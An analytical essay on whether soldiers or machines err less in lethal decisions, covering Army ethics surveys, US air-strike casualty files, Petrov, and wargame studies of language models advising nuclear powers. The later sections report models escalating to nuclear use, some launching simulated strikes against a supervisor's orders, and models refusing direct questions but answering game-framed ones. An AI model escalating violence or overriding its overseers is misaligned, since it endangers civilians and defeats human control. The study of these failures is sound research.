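This weakens the argument from responsibility as a practical reason for preferring soldiers to machines. Relatives of the people killed in Kabul can name the institution that killed their family members, but they have seen nobody punished. Sparrow could reply that prosecutors had someone to charge for My Lai, and that people can criticise an army for failing to punish a guilty man. If a machine had chosen the victims at My Lai, there might have been no guilty man to punish. An honest mistake may not deserve punishment, and the Pentagon usually gives this reason for not punishing its own people.

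### What soldiers told the Army in 2006

Famous disasters may be poor evidence about ordinary soldiers. Arkin bases his view of the average soldier mainly on *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), the report of an Army survey in Iraq. Researchers conducted the survey between 28 August and 3 October 2006, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). It was the fourth in a series on troops' mental health and the first to include questions about ethics.

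The team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines and held group discussions (Harben, 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*). It chose the units with the most exposure to combat, so the respondents were not typical of the whole force, according to Jelinek (2007, *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct*). The questionnaire covered respondents' own actions, such as hitting a civilian "when it was not necessary", and how far they agreed with various statements. Most of these figures come from the findings that Arkin reproduces, but those on torture come from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

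| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian | 55% | 40% |
| Would report a comrade for damaging property unnecessarily | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation and not known how to respond | 28% | 31% |

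About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians, by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Those who were very angry or had seen heavy combat were nearly twice as likely to say so. At the press conference, Major General Gale Pollock, the acting Army surgeon general, gave the 10 per cent figure but said shortly afterwards that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). She may have been referring only to torture.

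These results are bad enough to rule out Heller's ideal soldier, but they are hard to turn into a standard for machines. The researchers didn't ask whether anyone had killed a civilian unlawfully. They counted people rather than decisions, so a marine who kicked a man once during a tour counts as much as one who did it every week. The published figures also disagree. In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (2011), Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues give 44 per cent, rather than 55, as the share of soldiers who would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. They also say 13 per cent had damaged property, which is more than the official figure for property damage and violence combined.

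The Army surveyed another 2,195 soldiers in 2007 and got similar answers. In *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008), the predicted share of soldiers admitting misconduct rises during roughly the first nine months of a tour and then falls. The researchers attributed the rise to soldiers' growing experience of combat, but couldn't explain the fall in the same way.

Soldiers' behaviour can also change. Warner and colleagues studied a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq whose officers led 60- to 90-minute discussions of clips from war films such as *Platoon*. They compared 397 soldiers surveyed before the training with 421 surveyed about three months after it. The share who admitted damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for killing or injuring an innocent civilian rose from 41.6 to 64.4 per cent. The share who admitted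 hitting or kicking civilians also fell, from 6.1 to 3.3 per cent, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The study had no control group, and soldiers whose officers had just told them what to think may have become more careful about what they wrote down. Still, if so little training achieved even half of this effect, the average soldier of 2006 is too low a standard for a machine, and a fair comparison would be with soldiers the army had seriously tried to train.

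### The Pentagon's casualty files

Air strikes leave better records than patrols. In December 2021 the New York Times published an investigation by the journalist Azmat Khan, reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Khan had obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 confidential US military reviews of reported civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Reviewers had accepted 216 of the reports as "credible", meaning that a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. None of the files recorded a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action.

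The Times also visited the sites of about 100 strikes, where survivors' accounts often differed from what reviewers had seen from the air. According to the files, troops had mistaken civilians for fighters in only 4 per cent of cases. At the sites the Times visited, such mistakes were a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the civilians killed or injured. The reviewers had visited the scene of a strike in one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two.

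The worst example is Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, where American forces reported killing 85 fighters in July 2016. The military later accepted that between seven and 24 civilians might also have died. Khan counted more than 120 dead villagers, and survivors told her there had been no fighters near the houses. An army that doesn't check whom it has killed can count dead civilians as enemy fighters, whether people or software chose the targets.

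An earlier strike, on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in 2015, shows how a calculated estimate can mislead. Planners used a computer model to estimate how many civilians the strike would kill. The Dutch air force, which was to drop the bombs, accepted only strikes that were expected to kill no civilians. The planners reworked the attack until the model predicted no civilian deaths, although there were occupied apartment buildings nearby. The explosives in the factory blew up and killed as many as 70 people. Schwarz's complaint that people adjust such variables to suit their aims applies closely here, because people wanted an estimate of zero and accepted one that nobody should have believed.

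Lawrence Lewis, who advised the Pentagon on civilian casualties, told the Times that the military had used its more precise weapons to attack in places where it couldn't have attacked before, instead of using them to put fewer civilians at risk. If he is right, an army might use more accurate machines the same way and kill as many civilians as before, despite a lower error rate per strike.

### People who held back

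The former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre opens *Army of None* on the night of 26 September 1983. Three weeks earlier the Soviet military had shot down an airliner that had strayed into its airspace, killing 269 people, and it feared American retaliation. That night a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed no missiles. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds.

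The same armed forces had therefore made a terrible error and shown admirable restraint within a month. A better warning system might not have raised a false alarm because of the clouds, but Petrov's achievement was to doubt a system that reported an attack with high confidence. His job was to report an attack, not to order a response, so nobody knows what would have happened if he had reported the warning as genuine.

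The story of Vasily Arkhipov is less certain. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine, B-59, to make it surface. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow, and the heat on board was extreme. According to an officer on board, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped to calm him down, and B-59 surfaced. The account became widely known only about 40 years later, and other veterans have disputed how close the captain came to firing.

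At My Lai a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between American soldiers and a group of villagers. He told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and had the villagers flown to safety. Surveys occasionally record less dramatic interventions. Before the brigade in Iraq was trained, 34 of the 397 soldiers told Warner and colleagues that they had seen a comrade mistreat a civilian, and 20 said they had stopped one. These answers may overlap, and soldiers may overstate their own courage, but the results suggest that soldiers restrain each other more often than published cases indicate. A fleet of identical machines would lack this safeguard unless someone added a different system to check their decisions.

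Some officers who have made fatal or near-fatal mistakes still want people to decide whether to use force. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding a Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong place. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

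Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude. He would not let them decide in close combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to infer the child's intent. But he thinks software that flagged contradictions between his reports might have changed the outcome that day. His experience therefore supports giving commanders advisory software more than it supports trusting their unaided judgement. He also took the blame, which a machine in his position could not have done.

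### Why no error rate follows

The error rate that matters most is how often people attack when they ought to hold their fire. If *F* is the number of wrongful attacks and *R* is the number of times people rightly held back, the rate is

*F* / (*F* + *R*).

Inquiries identify some wrongful attacks, but the number of times soldiers rightly held their fire is almost unknown, so nobody knows how often they get the decision wrong. Suppose investigators establish that an army made 50 wrongful attacks during a war. If its soldiers rightly held their fire on 950 other occasions, their error rate was 5 per cent. If they did so on 99,950 occasions, it was 0.05 per cent. A machine with an error rate of 2 per cent would be an improvement in the first case, but in the second its error rate would be 40 times the soldiers'.

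Armies rarely investigate attacks that were called off. In one Mosul strike in the casualty files, operators twice aborted the attack because civilians had come into view, then attacked on the third attempt and killed a man pushing a cart. The two good decisions are on record only because that death led to a review, which Khan obtained.

The military accepted 216 of the 1,311 reports in the casualty files, about 16 per cent, but that is the share of allegations it believed, not how often strikes killed civilians. In an earlier study, Khan and a sociologist investigated 103 air strikes in a sample area of northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed a civilian. GIJN reports that this was 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed, so the official rate must have been about one strike in 155. If the sample was effectively random, the true rate in that area was probably between about 12 and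 28 per cent.

That is the most useful figure available, but it measures harm rather than error. It may include lawful and proportionate strikes that killed civilians, and miss reckless ones that killed none. It also leaves out every strike that somebody called off. Airwars, a British monitoring group, has a much larger database, with claims of 60,000 civilian deaths from air strikes and artillery in six countries since 2014. The database is good for finding deaths that armies have missed, but a count of deaths doesn't show how many decisions were made.

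Inquiries also examine some strikes more closely than others. The Kabul strike happened in a capital city, and reporters obtained security-camera footage of Ahmadi's day. After a strike killed 16 civilians in Mosul in January 2017, reviewers watched 82 seconds of video and dismissed the report of civilian deaths. The Pentagon acknowledged those deaths in 2020, after years of questions from the Times. Stories of restraint are selective too, and people remember Petrov because the stakes were so high. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, can't be used to estimate a purely human error rate if people were relying on software when they made those decisions.

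### What would supply a rate

An army could collect most of the missing data. It would have to log every time somebody seriously considered firing, including when no shot followed, and keep the video and messages. Strike cells, the operations rooms that direct air attacks, already produce many of these records. Independent investigators would take a random sample and find out who had actually been there, visiting the site where they could. A panel would judge whether each decision was right given what the commander knew, without being told how it had turned out. The panel should also count failures to fire, like the *Stark*'s, because otherwise a weapon that never fired would get a perfect score.

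Researchers could then give the same recordings to a machine and compare its decisions with those the soldiers made in the same cases. The comparison would be imperfect, because a machine in the field might have moved to get a better view, and the soldiers might have noticed something that no camera recorded.

Common errors can be compared using a manageable number of cases. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling a 6 per cent error rate from a 2 per cent one, researchers would need a little under 400 independent cases for each. Rare errors require many more. If a machine makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, researchers can be about 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that it wrongly attacks less than once in 1,000 cases would therefore take about 3,000 trials without a mistake.

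Governments make too few decisions about war for this method to work. Historians can list the wars that governments started and some of the crises they settled, but many wars that ministers briefly considered and rejected will have left no record. People also disagree about which decisions were errors. An absolute pacifist would count every decision to fight as one. Even for single attacks, a revisionist and a traditionalist could calculate very different error rates from the same complete records.

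## Whether AI can judge when to go to war

Governments rarely decide to go to war, so it is hard to find out whether a machine would decide better. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulated crises in which language models play or advise national leaders. Assaad and Williams (2026), two engineers at the Australian National University, wrote in *Technology and tactics* that, as far as they knew, AI influenced real decisions to go to war only indirectly, by helping to gather and analyse intelligence.

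### Starting a war and advising on one

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, expect AI to soon take a more direct part in decisions to go to war, in one of two ways. In automated self-defence, a machine works out and carries out a response that amounts to starting a war. In decision support, AI gives predictions or recommendations to leaders, who still decide.

Automated self-defence could start a war that nobody chose, for example through an automatic reply to a cyberattack or a clash between two countries' drones. The lawyer Ashley Deeks has imagined underwater drones that escalate partly because one of them can't recognise a warning shot. Phalanx also fires without human approval, but only at what is flying towards the ship. A drone that sinks another navy's submarine commits its government to far more, without a decision by anyone who has the authority to declare war.

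Erskine and Miller add that leaders who threaten each other count on the other side to respond as humans do, by hesitating, feeling fear and understanding signals. If a machine responds within seconds, a move one government meant as a warning may provoke the attack it was trying to prevent.

Erskine and Miller consider AI advice to leaders inevitable, because governments already use AI for so much else and fear falling behind their rivals. They argue that language models only imitate deliberation, and that a leader who mistakes the imitation for a considered judgement may stop making one himself. Their claim that these models always make things up and are sometimes right by chance goes too far, because current models solve hard problems much too often for chance to explain it. But a model could forecast a war well and still have no view about whether the war is worth fighting.

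A state that goes to war also owes its citizens and other states an explanation. The Chilcot inquiry could read what British ministers had written to each other about Iraq, but nobody can read a neural network's reasons in the same way. A government could avoid most of this problem by using software only for findings that people can check, such as a build-up of troops in satellite photographs. The problem would remain if a percentage with no explanation persuaded the cabinet to go to war.

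### Two conditions that look like forecasts

Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, examines the two moral conditions that seem best suited to calculation. One is that a war must have a reasonable prospect of success. The other is that limited force, such as a single missile strike or a temporary no-fly zone, is hard to justify if it is likely to grow into a war. This second condition comes from a newer set of principles about limited force.

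Renic opposes relying on AI for either, but he sets out the case for it. Leaders have long overestimated their chances of victory, even in wars fought for good reasons, and have gone to war out of revenge, fear and frustration. Experts can also underestimate a country's chances, as many did with Ukraine's in 2022, and advice based on their forecasts could have led a country with a just cause to give up. Grudges and group pressure don't sway software.

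His first objections are about accuracy. A system trained on biased data will repeat the bias, language models sometimes invent things, and their errors can be harder to find than a human analyst's. Morale, will and luck also help decide wars, and nobody can measure them reliably. But that limits human analysts too, and even without measuring morale, a forecaster can learn from past wars how often the side with more tanks loses.

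Renic's point about the meaning of success is harder to answer. Success for Ukraine could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state, and each has a different probability. NATO's military victory in Libya in 2011 was never in doubt, so good software would have predicted it. Libya then fell apart politically, and slave markets appeared on its coast. Renic thinks success should mean a just peace, and that what counts as a just peace and how much it is worth are moral and political questions.

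A minister using software could still have asked it what Libya would look like five years later. Renic fears that ministers would be less likely to ask, because they would already have a precise answer to an easier question. He wants leaders to cultivate a "tragic sensibility", which includes accepting that foresight has limits and that force can't right every injustice. False confidence therefore worries him more than ordinary error.

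He also warns of action bias, the tendency to do something when doing nothing would be better. Goalkeepers facing a penalty, for example, usually dive rather than stand still. A system that presents a president with five possible strikes may similarly encourage the president to act. Requiring every list to include holding back, with its likely consequences worked out as fully as those of the strikes, would help a little. Renic himself recommends leaving time in the process for legal and moral argument, and testing for the point at which people lose the ability or inclination to overrule the machine.

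Researchers could test whether software makes leaders overconfident. They could give two groups of officials the same file on a crisis, add a machine's estimate of success to one group's copy, and compare the questions each group asks before deciding.

### An adviser without wishful thinking

AI may be most useful here in tasks that don't require wisdom. Leaders often receive accurate warnings, as Blair did before the invasion of Iraq, but the warnings tend to come from subordinates who have careers to protect. Software could generate the unwelcome argument every time. It could compare a plan with the results of similar plans, or record which advisers had been right before. Renic cites Holmes and Wheeler, who suggest that combining such analysis with human emotional understanding could help leaders in a nuclear crisis see how frightened the other side is. This might prevent some of the wars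 that start when one government mistakes another's defensive preparations for a coming attack.

A leader could still ignore such advice, though. Language models also tend to agree with the person using them, so a president who describes his plan with enthusiasm may get a favourable response.

A government might try to avoid the danger by using software only to generate arguments against war. That would be safer for a government too eager to fight, but it could hurt a country under attack. In February 2022, for example, most experts expected Ukraine to lose, and an adviser in Kyiv could have cited them to argue against fighting back.

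### How many wars it takes to test a forecaster

Suppose that before each war a forecaster predicts whether the side that starts it will achieve its aims, and is right 70 per cent of the time. Someone tossing a coin would be right half the time. A researcher wants to tell the two apart. She accepts a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the forecaster's skill if it is real. The number of independent, comparable wars she needs is

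*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 47.

One standard academic list contains about 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, or roughly one every two years. At that rate, the test would take about 90 years. The wars also wouldn't be comparable, because an invasion in the age of cavalry is a poor guide to one with drones, and they wouldn't be independent if one led to another.

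A government would also want to know whether the machine was better than its existing advisers, not just better than a coin toss. If the machine is right 70 per cent of the time and the advisers 60 per cent, and their errors are unrelated, detecting the difference would take roughly 360 wars.

Testing a language model on past wars doesn't reliably show whether it can forecast, because its training data includes how those wars ended. It may reproduce the outcome of the Falklands War from that data rather than predict it. Researchers can remove the names and dates, but the model may still identify the war from other details, such as cold islands far from the country defending them. Researchers could use only wars that began after the model's training ended, but there are very few.

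For limited strikes, the probabilities that matter can be even smaller. A strike might be expected to prevent attacks that would kill 2,000 people, but risk setting off a war that would kill 100,000. Counting deaths alone, the strike is worthwhile only if the chance of war is below 2 per cent, so it would be justified if software put that chance at 1 per cent but not at 3 per cent. It would take roughly 300 comparable strikes to find out which estimate was right. Renic's worry about false confidence is most convincing in a case like this, because both estimates sound reassuringly small.

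People can come to trust AI on questions that come up often. Between 2019 and 2021 an American special forces unit used a system called Raven Sentry to predict insurgent attacks in Afghanistan, reportedly with about 70 per cent accuracy. Attacks were frequent enough for its users to learn whether to trust its predictions. A government could test an AI adviser in the same way on hundreds of smaller questions, such as whether an ally will send troops or a town will fall within a month. The government would then have to assume that an adviser good at those questions could also judge whether a war will achieve its aims.

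### Early simulations with language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models by having them run invented countries in a wargame. The models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to start arms races. They sometimes justified their moves by the need to deter an enemy or strike first.

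*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that the models chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but that most occasionally took extreme violent action. It also describes a 2025 follow-up with 12 later models, in which some launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders and those with stronger reasoning were no safer.

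Few of these studies compare models with people. Max Lamparth and colleagues did so in 2024 by giving language models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers shifted when the scenario changed. This is the most useful comparison available, though the experts were playing a game and might act differently in office.

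In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) studied what models do once a conflict is under way. He ran 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, set in three regions of the world. All three models attacked civilian objects, which the rule of distinction forbids. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The average civilian toll that Drinkall assigned to the models' strikes also rose during the crisis, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

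These results are about how a war is fought, but they also matter for the decision to fight. To judge whether a war would be proportionate, a government must estimate the harm its own forces will do. If it plans to let software choose targets, an estimate based on the first week could be much too low.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built a more elaborate game in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. They played it 21 times, for 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's move with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was accidental.

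In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for the battlefield. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
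| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but both times an accident had turned a lesser nuclear move into the largest one. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war the one time it reached it.

No model in any game chose any of the eight options ranging from a minimal concession to surrender, even when it was losing badly. After a nuclear threat or attack, opponents reduced their level of force only 25 per cent of the time.

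GPT-5.2 also behaved differently when it faced a deadline. It was cautious in games without one and lost all four that it played against the other models. When there was a deadline, it won six out of eight games, and the median of its highest moves rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ended at 1,000. Payne admits that the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the games without deadlines would have thought it was a restrained adviser.

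The games offer little support for the hope that AI would correct leaders' wishful thinking. Even without fear or vanity, software may wrongly expect the other side to give in. GPT-5.2 regularly underestimated how aggressive its opponents would be. In another case, Claude was far ahead on the eleventh of 12 turns and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

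### Whether the model or the game escalates

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected to reproduce these results but at first could not. They put two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, into a crisis over a disputed border and let the AI players set their own aims. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again. In the third version, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

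League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the objective a player is given rather than from the model's character. Models may instead escalate because they learn from texts full of Cold War strategy, which give far more attention to threats than to compromise. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could write any move, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. They say they can't tell which difference mattered.

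If they are right about objectives, Payne's figures are weaker evidence about the models than they seem, but that should not reassure governments much. A government that consults AI about a disputed border usually wants to settle the dispute on its own terms. Wiener's warning about badly specified purposes would apply to any model that pursued that goal.

### The same question, asked again

If a model is judging a crisis on its merits, its answer should stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of which were about how far to escalate in a crisis. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure. They gave every version to each of eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

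In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended using them in less than 2 per cent of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

More worryingly, when asked the same question five times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of the escalation cases. In 24 per cent, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations for an identical situation, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 the figure was 42 per cent. A minister who asked once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. She could sensibly ask 20 times and look at the spread, but if 14 answers recommended restraint and six recommended a nuclear threat, she would still have to decide what to do.

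The models' answers also varied with the country they were advising. Averaged across the models, nuclear recommendations made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some of the difference may be appropriate. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

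A model's advice can also depend on the language of the question, and it is harder to see how that could be morally relevant. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in a game against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. Launching always won, and the instructions didn't mention civilians or ethics. When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it recommended a launch in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones. In Japanese, it often raised moral costs unprompted.

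Touchent then gave Claude Sonnet the English question about the country that was already winning and told it to reason in Japanese. It recommended a launch 37 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent when he told it to reason in English. The second figure should probably trouble a government more, because the rate was only 40 per cent with no instruction about language, when Claude would presumably have reasoned in English anyway. Five of the other models recommended a launch in most runs in every language.

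The newest models in these studies appear in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which describes a game about sovereignty over Greenland. All eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, escalated more after prompts that emphasised coercion. Escalation in the game included harsh rhetoric and economic pressure, so the result is better evidence that prompts influence current models than that these models tend to choose war.

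### What a simulated crisis can show

A simulation can show that a model has a particular fault. If changing the language changes the advice, the advice depends on something it shouldn't, and engineers can check whether the next version has the same problem. Stronger models have replaced the ones in these studies, so the percentages are out of date, but researchers can repeat the tests on newer models.

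No simulation can show how often a model would recommend war in a real crisis, because that would depend on who was asking, what they wanted, and what else they had told it. Touchent presented his question as a board game partly because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. In a real crisis, a model might likewise refuse a president who asked directly but give a list of targets to an aide who presented the question as a planning exercise.

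Without a human comparison, a high rate of escalation is also hard to interpret. Human players might use nuclear weapons in Payne's game too, since nobody dies and giving up territory loses the game. Leaders in office have faced real nuclear crises for 80 years without using nuclear weapons. Payne points out that this record may be partly luck, because if a crisis had led to nuclear war, few people might have survived to study it.

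Another problem with open-ended wargames, according to Matlin (2026) in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, is that a language model may both play the countries and decide the results of their moves. If a model acting as referee exaggerates every incident, a cautious player can look aggressive. Matlin thinks wargames of this kind are useful for finding a model's weaknesses, but that passing one doesn't make a model safe to rely on. He would bar such games from influencing military plans or policy unless someone had first made a safety case that others could audit.

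These simulations also leave out most of the questions just war theorists ask. They measure escalation, so a model that never escalated would score well even if it advised a country to let its neighbour be massacred. A test of moral judgement would need to vary the conditions for a just war one at a time, like the facts in the captain's case. For example, if an attacker that had refused all talks offered to withdraw, a model that properly judged whether war was a last resort should become less willing to recommend it.

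Such a test would be possible with hundreds of invented cases, unlike the test that needs 47 wars. But pacifists and just war theorists would still disagree about the right answers.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments have made clearer promises about nuclear weapons than about any other decision to use force. Erskine and Miller quote several. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would "maintain human control" of nuclear decisions. In its 2024 planning guidance, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. In September that year, 61 states supported a Seoul summit document that used almost the same wording. Two months later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions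 to use nuclear weapons.

Erskine and Miller concluded in January 2026 that there was an international consensus. In August Jensen and colleagues counted seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having made the commitment in some form. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. The promises are political statements. The Seoul document is not legally binding, and a later American government could replace the American guidance.

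The wordings also provide different safeguards. A promise of human control over the decision might well have permitted the Soviet Perimeter system, because officers in the bunker had to take the last step. The American wording also covers actions that are critical to informing the president, so it should keep a person in a position like Petrov's, able to doubt a warning before it reaches the president. But it doesn't stop AI from producing much of the analysis the president reads. Erskine and Miller note that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which may each use their own systems, so the president could receive several AI assessments that contradict each other.

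AI could also make nuclear war more likely even if it advises no one. If it helps one country find another's submarines, the second country may fear losing its weapons and be tempted to use them first. A promise that a human will make the decision does not remove that fear.

No comparable promise covers the decision to start a conventional war. By November 2023, 51 countries had signed a declaration on responsible military AI, but it deals with weapons and the law on the conduct of war. Erskine and Miller write that limits on AI in decisions to go to war have rarely come up in negotiations. In December 2024, however, the UN General Assembly asked for views on military uses of AI beyond autonomous weapons. A nuclear power could therefore keep its promise and still start a conventional war on an AI's advice, and that war could lead to a nuclear crisis.

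## Whether human approval keeps the judgement human

Most people who object to machines making lethal decisions accept machine advice, provided that a person has the final say. In his encyclical, Pope Leo demands human control of lethal force, and nuclear powers have promised to keep a human in the loop. Neither the encyclical nor the promises specify what the person has to do. One officer may compare a recommendation with everything else she knows before she approves it, while another may approve whatever appears on the screen. The second officer has delegated the decision, although both approvals look the same in the log.

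The two officers differ in how they would have responded to a bad recommendation. Suppose software advises the captain to bomb the yard below the family's flat. Her approval is a judgement if she would have refused on seeing a light go on upstairs, but a formality if she would have approved anyway, even if bombing happens to be right. Nobody can observe what she would have done, so an army has to look for indirect evidence. In September 2026, witnesses warned the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

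### Why people defer to machines

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can lead a person to act on a bad recommendation or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft. All the students had accurate gauges, and some also had a computer that gave warnings. Students with the computer missed about 41 per cent of the problems it failed to flag, while those with only the gauges missed about 3 per cent of the same problems.

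Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied bad recommendations in a simulated drone strike, first with 135 students in a laboratory and then with 423 people online. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike can cause. Participants then saw eight images of possible targets, each for less than a second and with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it showed an enemy or a civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer before choosing whether to fire.

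The participants didn't know that the robot was guessing at random. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their answers about six times in ten in the laboratory and two times in three online. Their first answers were right about 70 per cent of the time, and because the robot's guesses were random, those answers were just as likely to be right when it disagreed. Someone who switched every time would have been right in only about 30 per cent of those cases. The robot's agreement also made people more confident.

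These participants weren't trained officers, and they could check the robot only against a fading memory. Listening to a second observer is often sensible in that position. But most of them deferred to the robot even though they had formed their own view first, which is a common proposal for keeping human judgement independent.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. Some received suggestions from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them worse at supervising AI.

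Time pressure adds to the problem because an officer can accept a recommendation almost instantly but needs time to check it. When 50 recommendations are waiting, each careful check also leaves less time for the others.

### Patriot, 2003

On 23 March 2003, in the first week of the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait detected an approaching aircraft. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar and would therefore directly threaten the crew. The battery sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The aircraft was a British Tornado returning to base, and both men on board, Kevin Main and David Williams, died.

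A British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for this type of missile were too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world instead of only those Iraq might have had. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of air traffic. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats and had not taught them to spot false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

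Ten days later another Patriot battery killed Nathan White, an American navy pilot, after the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to be ready in case she had to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. She had meant only to prepare for a launch, whereas the crew that shot down the Tornado had approved an attack.

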